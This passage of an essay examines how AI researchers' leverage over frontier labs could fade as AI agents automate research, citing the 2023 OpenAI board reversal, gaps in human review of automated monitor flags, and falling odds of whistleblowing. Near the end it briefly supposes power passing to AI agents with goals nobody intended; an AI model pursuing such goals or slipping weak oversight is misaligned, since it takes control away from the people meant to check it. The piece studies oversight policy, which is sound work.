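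Researchers can also use their leverage to override the people formally in charge. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive. Microsoft offered a job to anyone who wanted to leave, and the threat of a mass departure forced the board to reverse its decision, according to Fortune (2023). Brookings treats this as an example of workers' power, but the board's job was to hold the company to its mission, and the employees who overrode it weren't accountable to anyone outside the company.

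Elected governments may now face a similar problem. Curi writes that any deal the companies make with Washington will have to satisfy their top scientists, some of whom have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A source close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, though a White House official praised the company as a partner. Researchers who own shares may also benefit from rules that new competitors find hard to meet, so their support for regulation may be partly self-interested.

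Still, their power is mostly the power to refuse. Brookings notes that executives control the budgets and that probably no single employee could stop a release. The July letter also asked for government action instead of claiming that the labs should decide. Jason Wolfe, a signatory from OpenAI, wrote that democratic processes should determine the pace of progress. The charge that they are an unaccountable elite therefore fits the events of 2023 better than it fits the letter.

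A group of more than a thousand people who disagree about many things is much less dangerous than five people who control a model nobody else has. But the larger group is not a dependable check, because its members act only on the issues they care about.

### If labs need fewer people

Researchers' leverage could fall quickly once AI does most of their work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of a human researcher. If agents and people were interchangeable, a walkout by a quarter of the researchers would cost the lab

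0.25 × 1 / (1 + 5.7) = 3.7%

of its workdays. If the agents could do nothing without those researchers' direction, it would cost 25%.

Today the loss would probably be closer to 25%, because people still set the main research directions. Anthropic found that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. While people remain the bottleneck, each of them may even gain leverage. That would change once agents could choose experiments as well as run them. Pistillo and colleagues report that the companies expect to fully automate research between 2027 and 2028.

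Executives could keep their power for longer than their staff. Pistillo and colleagues note that senior people, including chief scientists and chief executives, make decisions such as whether to deploy a model. If their jobs are the last to be automated, a few leaders could direct a lab that no longer needs the researchers who might have resisted them.

A smaller staff also means fewer people who could report misuse of the lab's model. If each person who knows about a misuse has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is over 99% with a hundred people and about 23% with five. The lab's secret methods would also be safer, because fewer people could leak them. Automation could make a hidden lead last longer while removing people who might object to how the lab uses it.

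AI agents could do some of the checking by refusing harmful orders or reporting them. But the people giving the orders may also control how the lab trains its agents. Human oversight is already limited. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them.

Labs may not shrink soon, because a researcher who can direct many AI agents is worth more to an employer, and labs could move people from research into oversight. If staff numbers do fall, elite researchers will lose their power, but the public won't necessarily gain it. That power could pass to executives, to governments that can command them, or, as Pistillo and colleagues warn, to AI agents with goals nobody intended.

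Researchers who want their influence to outlast their jobs would have to turn it into rules while labs still need their work. Brookings suggests works councils, which give employees a formal say in management, or a staff representative on the board. Neither would have much effect at a company with hardly any staff. Outside monitors and disclosure laws that cover internal models would still be effective there. The three dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit such monitors.
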